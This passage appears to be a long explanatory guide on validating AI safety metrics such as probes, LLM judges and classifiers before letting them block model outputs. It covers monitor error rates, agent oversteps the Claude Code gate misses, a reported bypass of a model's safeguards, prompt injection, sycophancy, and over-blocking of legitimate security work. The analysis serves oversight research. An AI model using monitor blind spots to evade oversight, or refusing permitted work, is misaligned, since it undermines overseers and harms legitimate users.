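# Measuring New AI Safety Metrics in Production Before Using Them to Block Model Outputs

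## What does it mean to let a safety metric block a model's output?

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run software to catch users who want help with something dangerous and, increasingly, to catch dangerous actions by the models themselves. Much of this software produces a safety metric, which is a number computed from a model's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions to indicate harm or the risk of it. For example, a metric might measure how strongly a conversation resembles a request for help with a weapon, or how likely a command is to destroy somebody's data. An operator can use the metric only for observation, in reports and charts, or can also connect it to the product so that a high value automatically blocks the answer.

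When a safety metric can block a model's output, its errors directly affect users. An error in a chart of last week's traffic wastes an analyst's afternoon, but a wrongful block leaves someone with a legitimate question without an answer, and this may happen thousands of times before anyone investigates. Operators therefore have reason to measure a new metric on real traffic before they let it block anything, and to do so quickly, because harm continues in the meantime.

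### The path of one request

A user or a program sends the model text, called a prompt. The model answers in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each token as the model produces it. A model working as an agent also writes tool calls, instructions for other software to run a command, fetch a web page or edit a file.

Scoring can start with the prompt alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) did this for cyberattack requests sent to Gemini, Google's language model, and compared two instruments. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers computed as the model processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. The second was an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to label another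 model's exchanges. LLM judges tend to work better on unfamiliar material, but they cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

A prompt can look harmless until the answer reveals its purpose, so other systems keep scoring while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic built around its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange throughout generation, averaging over successive tokens so that a single odd token is unlikely to trigger anything by itself. About 5.5% of traffic scored high enough to go to a second stage, a safety classifier, which is a smaller model that scores exchanges for one defined kind of harm. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. If the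 answer is streamed, a single flag cuts off the rest, but the user may already have read the beginning. The metric also has more chances to wrongly flag a long harmless answer than a short one.

A safety metric has to score a tool call before the call runs, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When an action could do real damage, an LLM judge receives the user's messages and the proposed tool call and returns a quick yes or no. If the quick answer is to block, the judge runs again and reasons in writing before making the final decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the judge's input so that a persuasive rationale can't lead it to approve a bad command.

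### Score, threshold and action

When people say a classifier "blocks" a request, they are describing the result of three separate choices by the operator: which score to compute, at what value to react, and how to react.

Kramár and colleagues keep these apart in their notation. The probe gives an exchange *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1. A threshold τ turns the score into a decision: the metric flags the exchange if *s(x)* > τ. What follows is left open; the operator can then "run a misuse mitigation", whatever that may be. To set τ they minimised a weighted average of error rates on a set of validation prompts. Flags on ordinary traffic carried a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and flags on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. Those weights are a judgement about whose trouble matters most, and another operator could choose others and get a different threshold from the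 very same probe. (An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no such dial. Its cut-off lies in the wording of its prompt.)

Sometimes the operator sets a threshold that it knows will catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to fire on some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It accepted many of the resulting false alarms by design, to reduce the chance of missing something dangerous.

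The action a flag triggers is just as adjustable. A block automatically stops or withholds the output, while an alert notifies a person or opens a review and leaves the output alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor on GPT-6 Astra pauses an agent's task, a user in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. Anthropic says that for most blocked queries to Fable 5 and its successor, an older, less capable model may answer instead. In OpenAI's own training runs, the most serious flags page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

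How accurate a metric must be depends on what it triggers. In Anthropic's test, the tool-call gate in Claude Code wrongly denied 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors were independent and each denial ended the session, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would be cut short. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the denial and tries another approach, and the gate escalates to a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable".

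### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an operator runs a metric on 100,000 exchanges and then, with great effort, finds out whether the metric was right about each one. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 320 (false positives) | 99,580 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
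| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Five rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what goes under the fraction line.

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all exchanges that are harmful: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the metric flags, rightly or wrongly: 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags: 320 out of 99,900, or about 0.32%.
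- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful: 80 out of 400, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.

The flag rate and the false-positive rate measure different things, though people do use them interchangeably when they are as close as they are here. If a week had 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100 and the metric performed exactly as before, the flag rate would climb to about 1.1% while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.32%. A worthless metric that flagged 400 exchanges at random would also have a flag rate of 0.4%, but on average it would catch less than one of the original 100 harmful exchanges.

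Cunningham and colleagues ran their system for a month in shadow mode, scoring live traffic and recording what the system would have done without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. They call this figure both a flag rate and a refusal rate, and elsewhere write of an improved false-positive rate. These are different measures, but false positives cannot outnumber flags, so when nearly all traffic is harmless the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. The figure does not measure recall, the share of harmful exchanges that the system catches. For that the team relied on a separate exercise, in which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is evidence that the system resists determined attackers, but it does not measure recall in ordinary traffic.

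Anthropic measured the Claude Code gate's two error rates on separate samples. The false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The gate missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than its user authorised. These rates alone don't determine the gate's precision, which also depends on how common such oversteps are.

Using the table also requires someone to decide which row each exchange belongs in. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and it deliberately blocks a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests. An auditor who counts low-risk dual use as harmless will calculate a much higher false-positive rate than one who counts it as harmful, even with the same classifier and traffic.

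### What makes a metric new

For this purpose, a metric is new if it has no track record on the traffic, the model or the harm it will be used to judge. Lacking any one of the three is enough, so a metric that has been used for years can become new again as soon as one of them changes.

A metric can perform differently when the traffic changes. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds on three earlier systems to give a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the rates were fortunately lower rather than higher, between 0.036% and 0.073%. Kramár and colleagues had a probe that missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in very long ones, which were absent from its training. A probe's record also does not automatically carry over to the next model release, because the probe reads the activations of one particular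 model.

The harm can also be new. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier within weeks to target the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for this increase in its announcement.

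A metric that blocks individual outputs is different from an evaluation used to decide whether to release a model at all, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists both: a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", and monitoring of all tool-using activity in the released product. The evaluation runs on tests that the developer has chosen, and people can argue over the result before they decide. The monitor has to judge each action in seconds, on material nobody chose, so a good result in the evaluation is weak evidence about the monitor's error rates. The word "threshold" also means different things in the two settings. When OpenAI wrote that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it meant that the model had reached a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, not that any user's request had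 crossed a limit.

### Blocking too early and waiting too long

Letting a metric block outputs too soon most obviously hurts users who are doing nothing harmful. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no direct connection to security.

Blocking outputs also gives the operator unjustified confidence in the metric, because every block leaves a record but a miss usually doesn't. In the invented example, the operator would see 400 interventions but would need a separate search to find any of the 20 failures. A team looking at that record may well relax its other precautions. Anthropic acknowledged this risk with Claude Code. It judged a gate that misses 17% of real oversteps to be a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but "arguably" a regression for someone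 who had been reading every command carefully.

Harmful outputs still get through while a metric is tested without blocking, and the existing safeguard may be weaker than its owners suppose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. If real users are similarly inattentive, a long trial with users as the only safeguard lets through most of the dangerous commands a block would have stopped. I would not rely on the exact gap, though, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, the comparison covers only dangerous commands and so leaves out false alarms, and the company published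 it in support of a product change.

The usual advice for balancing these harms is to give a metric control over outputs in steps. The operator defines the harm, validates the score offline against labelled examples, runs it in shadow mode, lets it send alerts, lets it block in part (on some of the traffic, or only at the highest scores), and finally lets it block everywhere. Companies follow this order unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues ran shadow mode for a month, and Anthropic offered the Claude Code gate as an option before making it the default on most plans in August 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, described its approach with GPT-5.6 as starting conservatively and improving with real-world use, and its *Cybersecurity checks* says that systems "still being calibrated" may already limit developers' access while a review takes place. Whether the stepwise order works better therefore needs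 testing. It does only if the early steps expose errors that offline tests miss, and do so soon enough that the harm let through during the trial stays smaller than the harm a premature block would have done.

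## Why can a metric that did well in testing fail on live traffic?

Harm is usually much rarer in live traffic than in a test set, so most of a metric's flags may be wrong even if its error rates are the same as in testing. The error rates may also get worse, because users send kinds of material that the testers never tried. An operator can calculate the effect of rarity before launch, given a guess at how common the harm is, but has to measure the effect of unfamiliar material on live traffic.

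### Most flags are wrong when harm is rare

A metric that flags 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's weapons classifiers did in shadow mode, would flag 500 out of one million. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the metric has a recall of 90% (both figures are assumptions), the million exchanges include 10 harmful ones, and the metric flags 9 of them. The other 491 flags are wrong, so precision is 9 out of 500, or about 2%.

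The false-positive rate in this example is 491 out of 999,990, or about 0.049%. Even so, about 98% of the exchanges the metric flags are harmless. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny share of them is far more than the 9 harmful exchanges flagged.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

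precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged. When *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and the false-positive rate mostly determines the result. In the table, recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.049%, while only the prevalence changes.

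| Prevalence | Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 491 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 491 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 491 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 486 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 246 | 99.9% |

The metric has the same recall and false-positive rate in every row. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, raising its recall to 100% would only increase precision from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, about 1/55 of its current value.

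*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security, applying Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both, but raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, would produce about 100 false alarms a day and have a precision of 2%. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine.

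The "base-rate fallacy" in the title of Axelsson's paper is the common habit of ignoring prevalence in such judgements. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess that a positive result means they probably are.

Axelsson was mainly worried about the security officer who has to answer the alarms. Citing research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he argued that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, though he knew of no experiments on this in computer security. The same worry applies to alerts, because somebody has to read them. Blocking doesn't rely on a person reading alerts, but each false positive refuses a user's harmless exchange. In the example with a million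 exchanges, this would happen to about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm being prevented is, and can't be decided from the 2% precision alone.

Operators can improve precision by adding a second stage. Suppose the 500 flagged exchanges go to a slower classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would keep about 8 of the 9 correct flags and about 5 of the 491 wrong ones, for a precision of roughly 62%. The second classifier does well because 1.8% of the exchanges it receives are harmful, compared with 0.001% before the first stage. This calculation assumes that the harmless exchanges wrongly flagged by the first stage are no harder than average for the second. If both stages wrongly flag the same security questions as attacks, precision will improve much less.

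### Material that the test did not contain

All of this arithmetic assumes that the error rates from testing are accurate, which Axelsson also doubted. In an earlier version of his article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he noted a possible objection to an evaluation that seemed to show low false-alarm rates were attainable. The developers of the tested systems had received training data very similar to the evaluation data, so the evaluation may not have really tested how well the systems suppressed false alarms.

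Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the material a model has to handle differs from the material used to build or test it. Kramár and colleagues designed their study of Gemini's cyberattack probes to expose it. They followed standard practice by using different prompts to train the probes, choose the thresholds (validation) and run the final test. They also made the three sets different in kind, which is less common.

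The ordinary harmless prompts used for training included traffic from one Google product that uses Gemini, and those used for validation and testing included traffic from another. All of the test prompts were about coding, and none of the validation prompts were. Very long prompts appeared only in the test. The team made the harmless ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by attaching whole code repositories to real coding questions.

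The table shows some of the results. A probe computes a value for each token and combines these values into one score. The probes in the table differ mainly in how they combine the values.

| Metric | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using a weighted average | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
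| Same design, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe using the highest values | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as LLM judge | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The weighted-average probe missed most long attacks because a harmful request takes up a small part of a very long prompt and the average dilutes it.

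A probe that uses the highest values instead caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, an error Kramár and colleagues call overtriggering. In a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens, a few are likely to score high by accident. As a compromise, the team chose a design for further experiments that averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so that a short harmful passage still stands out but a single odd token matters less. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

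All four probes missed between 8.6% and 10% of short attacks, so testing on short prompts alone would have given little warning that one of them would miss 88% of long attacks.

A single summary score can also hide the problem. On the team's weighted error score, which counts false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily, the weighted-average probe scored 3.5% across the test sets, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.7%) and not very far behind the chosen probe (2.6%). An operator who looked only at this score could easily have picked a probe that is almost useless on long prompts.

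The overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of traffic, because it is the average of the rates for each kind of harmless exchange, weighted by how common that kind is. If 1% of harmless prompts were very long and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the probe that uses the highest values would flag 0.99 × 1.12% + 0.01 × 82.14%, or about 1.9%, of all harmless prompts. If the share of long prompts grew to 5%, perhaps because the product had started to accept larger files, the rate would rise to about 5.2% without any change to the probe.

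Even the chosen probe, used alone, would mostly flag harmless exchanges if harmful ones were rare. If it flagged 0.7% of harmless live traffic, as it did with ordinary coding prompts, it would produce about 7,000 wrong flags per million exchanges. With 10 harmful exchanges per million, only about 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues got a lower test error by using the probe's result in clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

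Their figures come from test sets, not live use of Gemini, and the team warns that many have wide error bars. Some of the sets also look small. Every error rate for harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. The chosen probe's rate of 11.5% would then mean seven wrong flags. Small samples can't explain a gap as large as 3% versus 88% of long attacks missed, but the better probes could easily rank differently on another sample.

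### Harmless requests about dangerous subjects

Every metric in the table flagged harmless security questions much more often than ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because this confusion is hard to avoid. Requests for help with an attack have a good deal in common with everyday programming, and they are very similar to requests from people who defend computer systems, because attackers and defenders may both start by asking where a flaw is. The study's harmless examples include questions about how a well-known data breach happened, requests to check code for weaknesses, and exercises from sites that teach security.

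The validation set contained no harmless security questions, so they had no influence on the thresholds. The team also gave false alarms on these questions the lowest weight in its error score, because it considered occasional ones acceptable. With error rates like these, security professionals would get far more false alarms than the average user, and an overall false-positive rate wouldn't show this.

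Schwarz (2026) tested this kind of confusion in *The Entanglement Wall*. He built simple probes for five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. He trained each probe on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. He used another 200 requests to choose which layer of the model to read and to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

He first checked the probes on 320 new harmful requests and on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The probes separated the two groups almost perfectly. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one with a probability of at least 0.996. (This probability is called the AUROC, and a coin toss would give 0.5.)

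Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 matched pairs. The requests in each pair share a subject and similar wording, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, depending on the model. The thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

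The probes still partly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But a threshold has to work across all subjects, and scores differ between subjects too. If a harmless question about malware scores higher than a harmful request about something milder, no single threshold can classify both correctly. When Schwarz used the matched pairs to help choose new thresholds, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33% on pairs held back from that choice. With their original thresholds, other types of classifier trained on the same 200 examples had the opposite problem, blocking at most 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

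Schwarz also trained two classifiers that used only the words or short strings of letters in a request, not the model's activations. They reached an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the first check, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs. Vocabulary alone seems nearly enough to pass the first check, so passing it is weak evidence that a metric can recognise a harmful request. But the activations do contain the information a probe needs, because classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs for three of the models reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on unseen pairs.

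Better training data can therefore fix much of this failure, but it can't supply facts that are missing from the text. Schwarz says the right label depends on the wording, the user's intention and the circumstances, including whether the user has permission. A probe has access only to the wording. In his pairs, the wording reveals what the user is asking for. In real security work, two people may send identical requests when only one has the system owner's permission.

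The study is small and artificial. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and only Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of the pairs. The requests are single, short and in English, and the probes are much cruder than Google's. Three further collections, with 380 pairs in all, showed the same drop for all five models, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of 70. Even so, the rates themselves are not forecasts for any product.

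A change in the type of text can harm a metric's performance as much as a change of subject. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The system includes a classifier trained on about 16,000 examples to recognise prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow somebody else's instructions. The classifier was right on 98.8% of the examples held back from the same collection.

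Fokou then gave the system 50 legitimate actions from normal software development, such as installing a package, writing a file or sending an email. In the strictest setting it blocked 18 of them. The injection classifier caused 14 of the blocks. It had been trained on passages of text labelled as injection or harmless, but here it had to judge file contents, email bodies and web requests. It labelled all 14 as injection with a confidence of 1.00, so its confidence scores didn't show that the material was unfamiliar. An LLM judge blocked the other four, which were commands it couldn't interpret without knowing what the agent was doing. Fokou notes that those four blocks might not recur in another run.

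In the default setting, seven types of action skip the injection classifier and go straight to the LLM judge, and the system blocked none of the 50 test actions. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 50 is still compatible with a true error rate of several percent. Fokou also wrote the system, assembled the test and refined the rules after earlier test runs, so the default setting should be tested on actions someone else chose.

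### What benchmarks full of harmful prompts leave out

Developers often report results on benchmarks in which a large share of the items are harmful, because a random sample of traffic might contain no harmful exchanges and so give no information about recall. But precision on such a benchmark can be much higher than on live traffic, where harmful exchanges are rarer. Schwarz's first check had 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests. On that mix, a metric with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99%. If only 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, the same metric would have a precision of 0.09%.

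Some benchmarks contain no harmless prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. A program that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) point out that all five of the public benchmarks they used have this limitation.

A team training small safety classifiers to imitate a larger one set aside 600 harmless prompts, favouring ones that look like violations. The larger classifier, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 4.8% of them, and the smallest of the new classifiers that generate their verdict as text flagged 3.8%, a difference of about six prompts. Because the team chose many difficult prompts, both false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

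XSTest is one of these collections, which are called over-refusal benchmarks. At the thresholds Schwarz had set, his probes flagged between zero and three of its 250 harmless prompts (0% to 1.2%). This is evidence that alarming words in an innocent request don't usually trigger the probes. If they had flagged 100, an operator would have had good reason to go no further with them.

A low score is harder to interpret. With 250 prompts, the smallest nonzero error rate that can be observed is 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 wrong flags in a million harmless exchanges. Even a probe that flags none of the 250 could have a true error rate as high as 1.5% on prompts of this kind, at the 95% confidence level. Testing on harmless prompts also doesn't measure recall, so a metric that never flags anything would pass.

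A more serious limitation is that each benchmark samples only some kinds of harmless request. Schwarz's probe for Llama 3.1 flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts, but at the same threshold it blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in his matched pairs. An operator whose customers include malware analysts would have learned very little from XSTest about how often the probe would block their harmless requests, and would need test prompts taken from those analysts' actual work.

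## How do you check that a score measures the harm it is named for?

Every error rate depends on someone deciding which exchanges are harmful. People can usually agree that a request for help with a weapon is harmful, but it is much harder to agree about emotional reliance on a chatbot, where a user depends on it for comfort to the detriment of the rest of their life. A score could match one team's labels for this harm perfectly and still measure something else, such as how affectionately people write. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a number tracks the concept it stands for.

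### The concept and its stand-in

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea to computer systems that make decisions about people. They distinguish a construct (the concept of interest) from its operationalisation (the procedure that turns it into a number). In one of their examples, models chose American patients for programmes that offer extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needed, but many of the models predicted how much the patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were very different from those of white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

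A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be wrong in the same way every time. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, applied here to a score for emotional reliance.

| Aspect | Question about the score |
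|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the highest-scoring conversations look like reliance to a sensible reader? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover everything in the definition and nothing outside it? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of reliance? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it free of things that aren't reliance, such as length or politeness? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the score nor the labels? |
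| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe about reliance? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to users when the operator acts on it? |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so there is no pass mark.

AI researchers often skip these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" given as an example. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An operator therefore can't assume that a published benchmark for a harm uses an agreed definition of that harm.

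### Writing the definition

A new metric starts with a definition specific enough for two strangers to apply it the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops one for emotional overreliance on companion chatbots, using conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Attachment and affection alone don't count. The team drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that a reader can look for in a single message, such as treating the chatbot as the final authority on an emotional decision or telling it that there is no need to talk to anyone else.

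Borderline cases need written rules too. In many of the donated conversations, users were playing characters in a story, and a character's declaration of love is little evidence of how the user feels. The team removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-play. In production, no researcher filters the conversations first, so the metric has to detect fiction itself or it will flag novelists and gamers.

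Nguyen and colleagues also recorded the consequences of reliance separately, using a list of 35 harms that count only if the text links them to the chatbot. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the 114 remaining transcripts, but a visible harm in only 10.5%. Two behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all recorded instances. A score that simply counted the 14 behaviours would therefore mostly measure how much people confide in a chatbot, which the definition doesn't treat as a problem.

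### Getting labels and measuring agreement

Next, several qualified people label the same conversations without seeing the metric's scores or each other's answers. If they saw a score of 0.9, they might look harder for signs of reliance, and their labels would partly reflect the score they are meant to check.

When the harm is rare, the human-labelled sample needs a higher share of positive cases than ordinary traffic. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, deliberately picked more responses from across the range of an LLM judge's scores. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme then labelled 60 responses without seeing the judge's results. Such a sample must include low-scoring responses to show what the metric misses. The study points out that the share of positives in the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence.

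Suppose two clinicians label 100 conversations selected in this way. The counts are invented.

| | Second clinician: reliance | Second clinician: no reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: reliance | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First clinician: no reliance | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100 conversations. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, however, because both of them answer "no reliance" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

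κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.75, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each clinician kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. Both would say "reliance" with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, and both would say "no reliance" with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, so *p*ₑ is 0.56. Kappa is then 0.19 / 0.44, or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

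Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used a language model to label emotions in online posts and checked its labels against those of human raters on 100 posts. For sadness, the model agreed with one rater on 90% of the posts, but kappa was only 0.26. Because 96% of the posts expressed sadness, chance alone would have produced about 86.5% agreement. Publishing the whole table of counts is therefore best, since it lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

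Low agreement often means that the guide needs more work. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, five coders tested their guide on five transcripts in two rounds and discussed their disagreements after each round. Three to five of them then labelled every transcript independently. Their median agreement on the reliance behaviours was 0.73, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. The lowest value, 0.53, was for compulsively returning to the chatbot, which is hard to see in a single message. The coders were co-authors of the study, from computer science and communication, so their agreement shows that the guide is usable but not that clinicians would accept it.

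### Comparing the score with the labels and with other evidence

Once the labels are settled, the operator can calculate how many positive cases the score finds and how many negative ones it wrongly flags. These results depend heavily on which negative cases are chosen. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models as detectors, one for each behaviour, with four negative messages for every positive one. Half of the negatives contained a different reliance behaviour, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising emotional talk.

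For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met the team's standard, which required an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of at least 0.70 and a similar result covering both classes. These scores would probably be lower on new data, because the team picked the best of many combinations of model and prompt using the same data that produced the scores. For some behaviours, the examples also came from very few people. The detector for distress about the attachment scored 0.955, but all the positive examples came from two transcripts.

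No detector found any instance of the remaining two behaviours, which were saying that there is no need to talk to others (five instances) and compulsively returning to the chatbot (one instance). These are too few to show much about how detectable the behaviours are. But the two behaviours are among the closest matches to the "exclusive" and "compulsive" parts of the definition. An operator who averaged over all 14 detectors could miss that the metric had never been shown to work on some of the behaviour that originally worried people.

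Labels based on a transcript also can't establish whether a person is dependent, so the score should be compared with evidence from outside the conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 classifiers built by prompting a language model to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. The researchers validated the classifiers directly on only a small set of internal examples, but they also compared the results with what users said about themselves. Among about 400 users who had answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the main classifiers more often.

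*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial that the same team ran with 981 participants over 28 days. The people who used ChatGPT most triggered the classifiers more often and also reported more emotional dependence on a questionnaire, which asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." This is useful evidence that the two measures agree, but it concerns groups of users. A classifier can correctly identify which group is more dependent on average and still be wrong about most of the individuals it flags. This matters because blocking acts on individuals. Phang and colleagues present the classifiers as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of single interactions.

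You can check a score against comparisons whose answer is already known. In the trial, participants assigned to personal conversations triggered the classifiers more often than the others did, as expected if the classifiers were detecting emotional content. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, so a sycophancy metric should give that version a worse score than its predecessor.

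### Ruling out topic, length, language and tone
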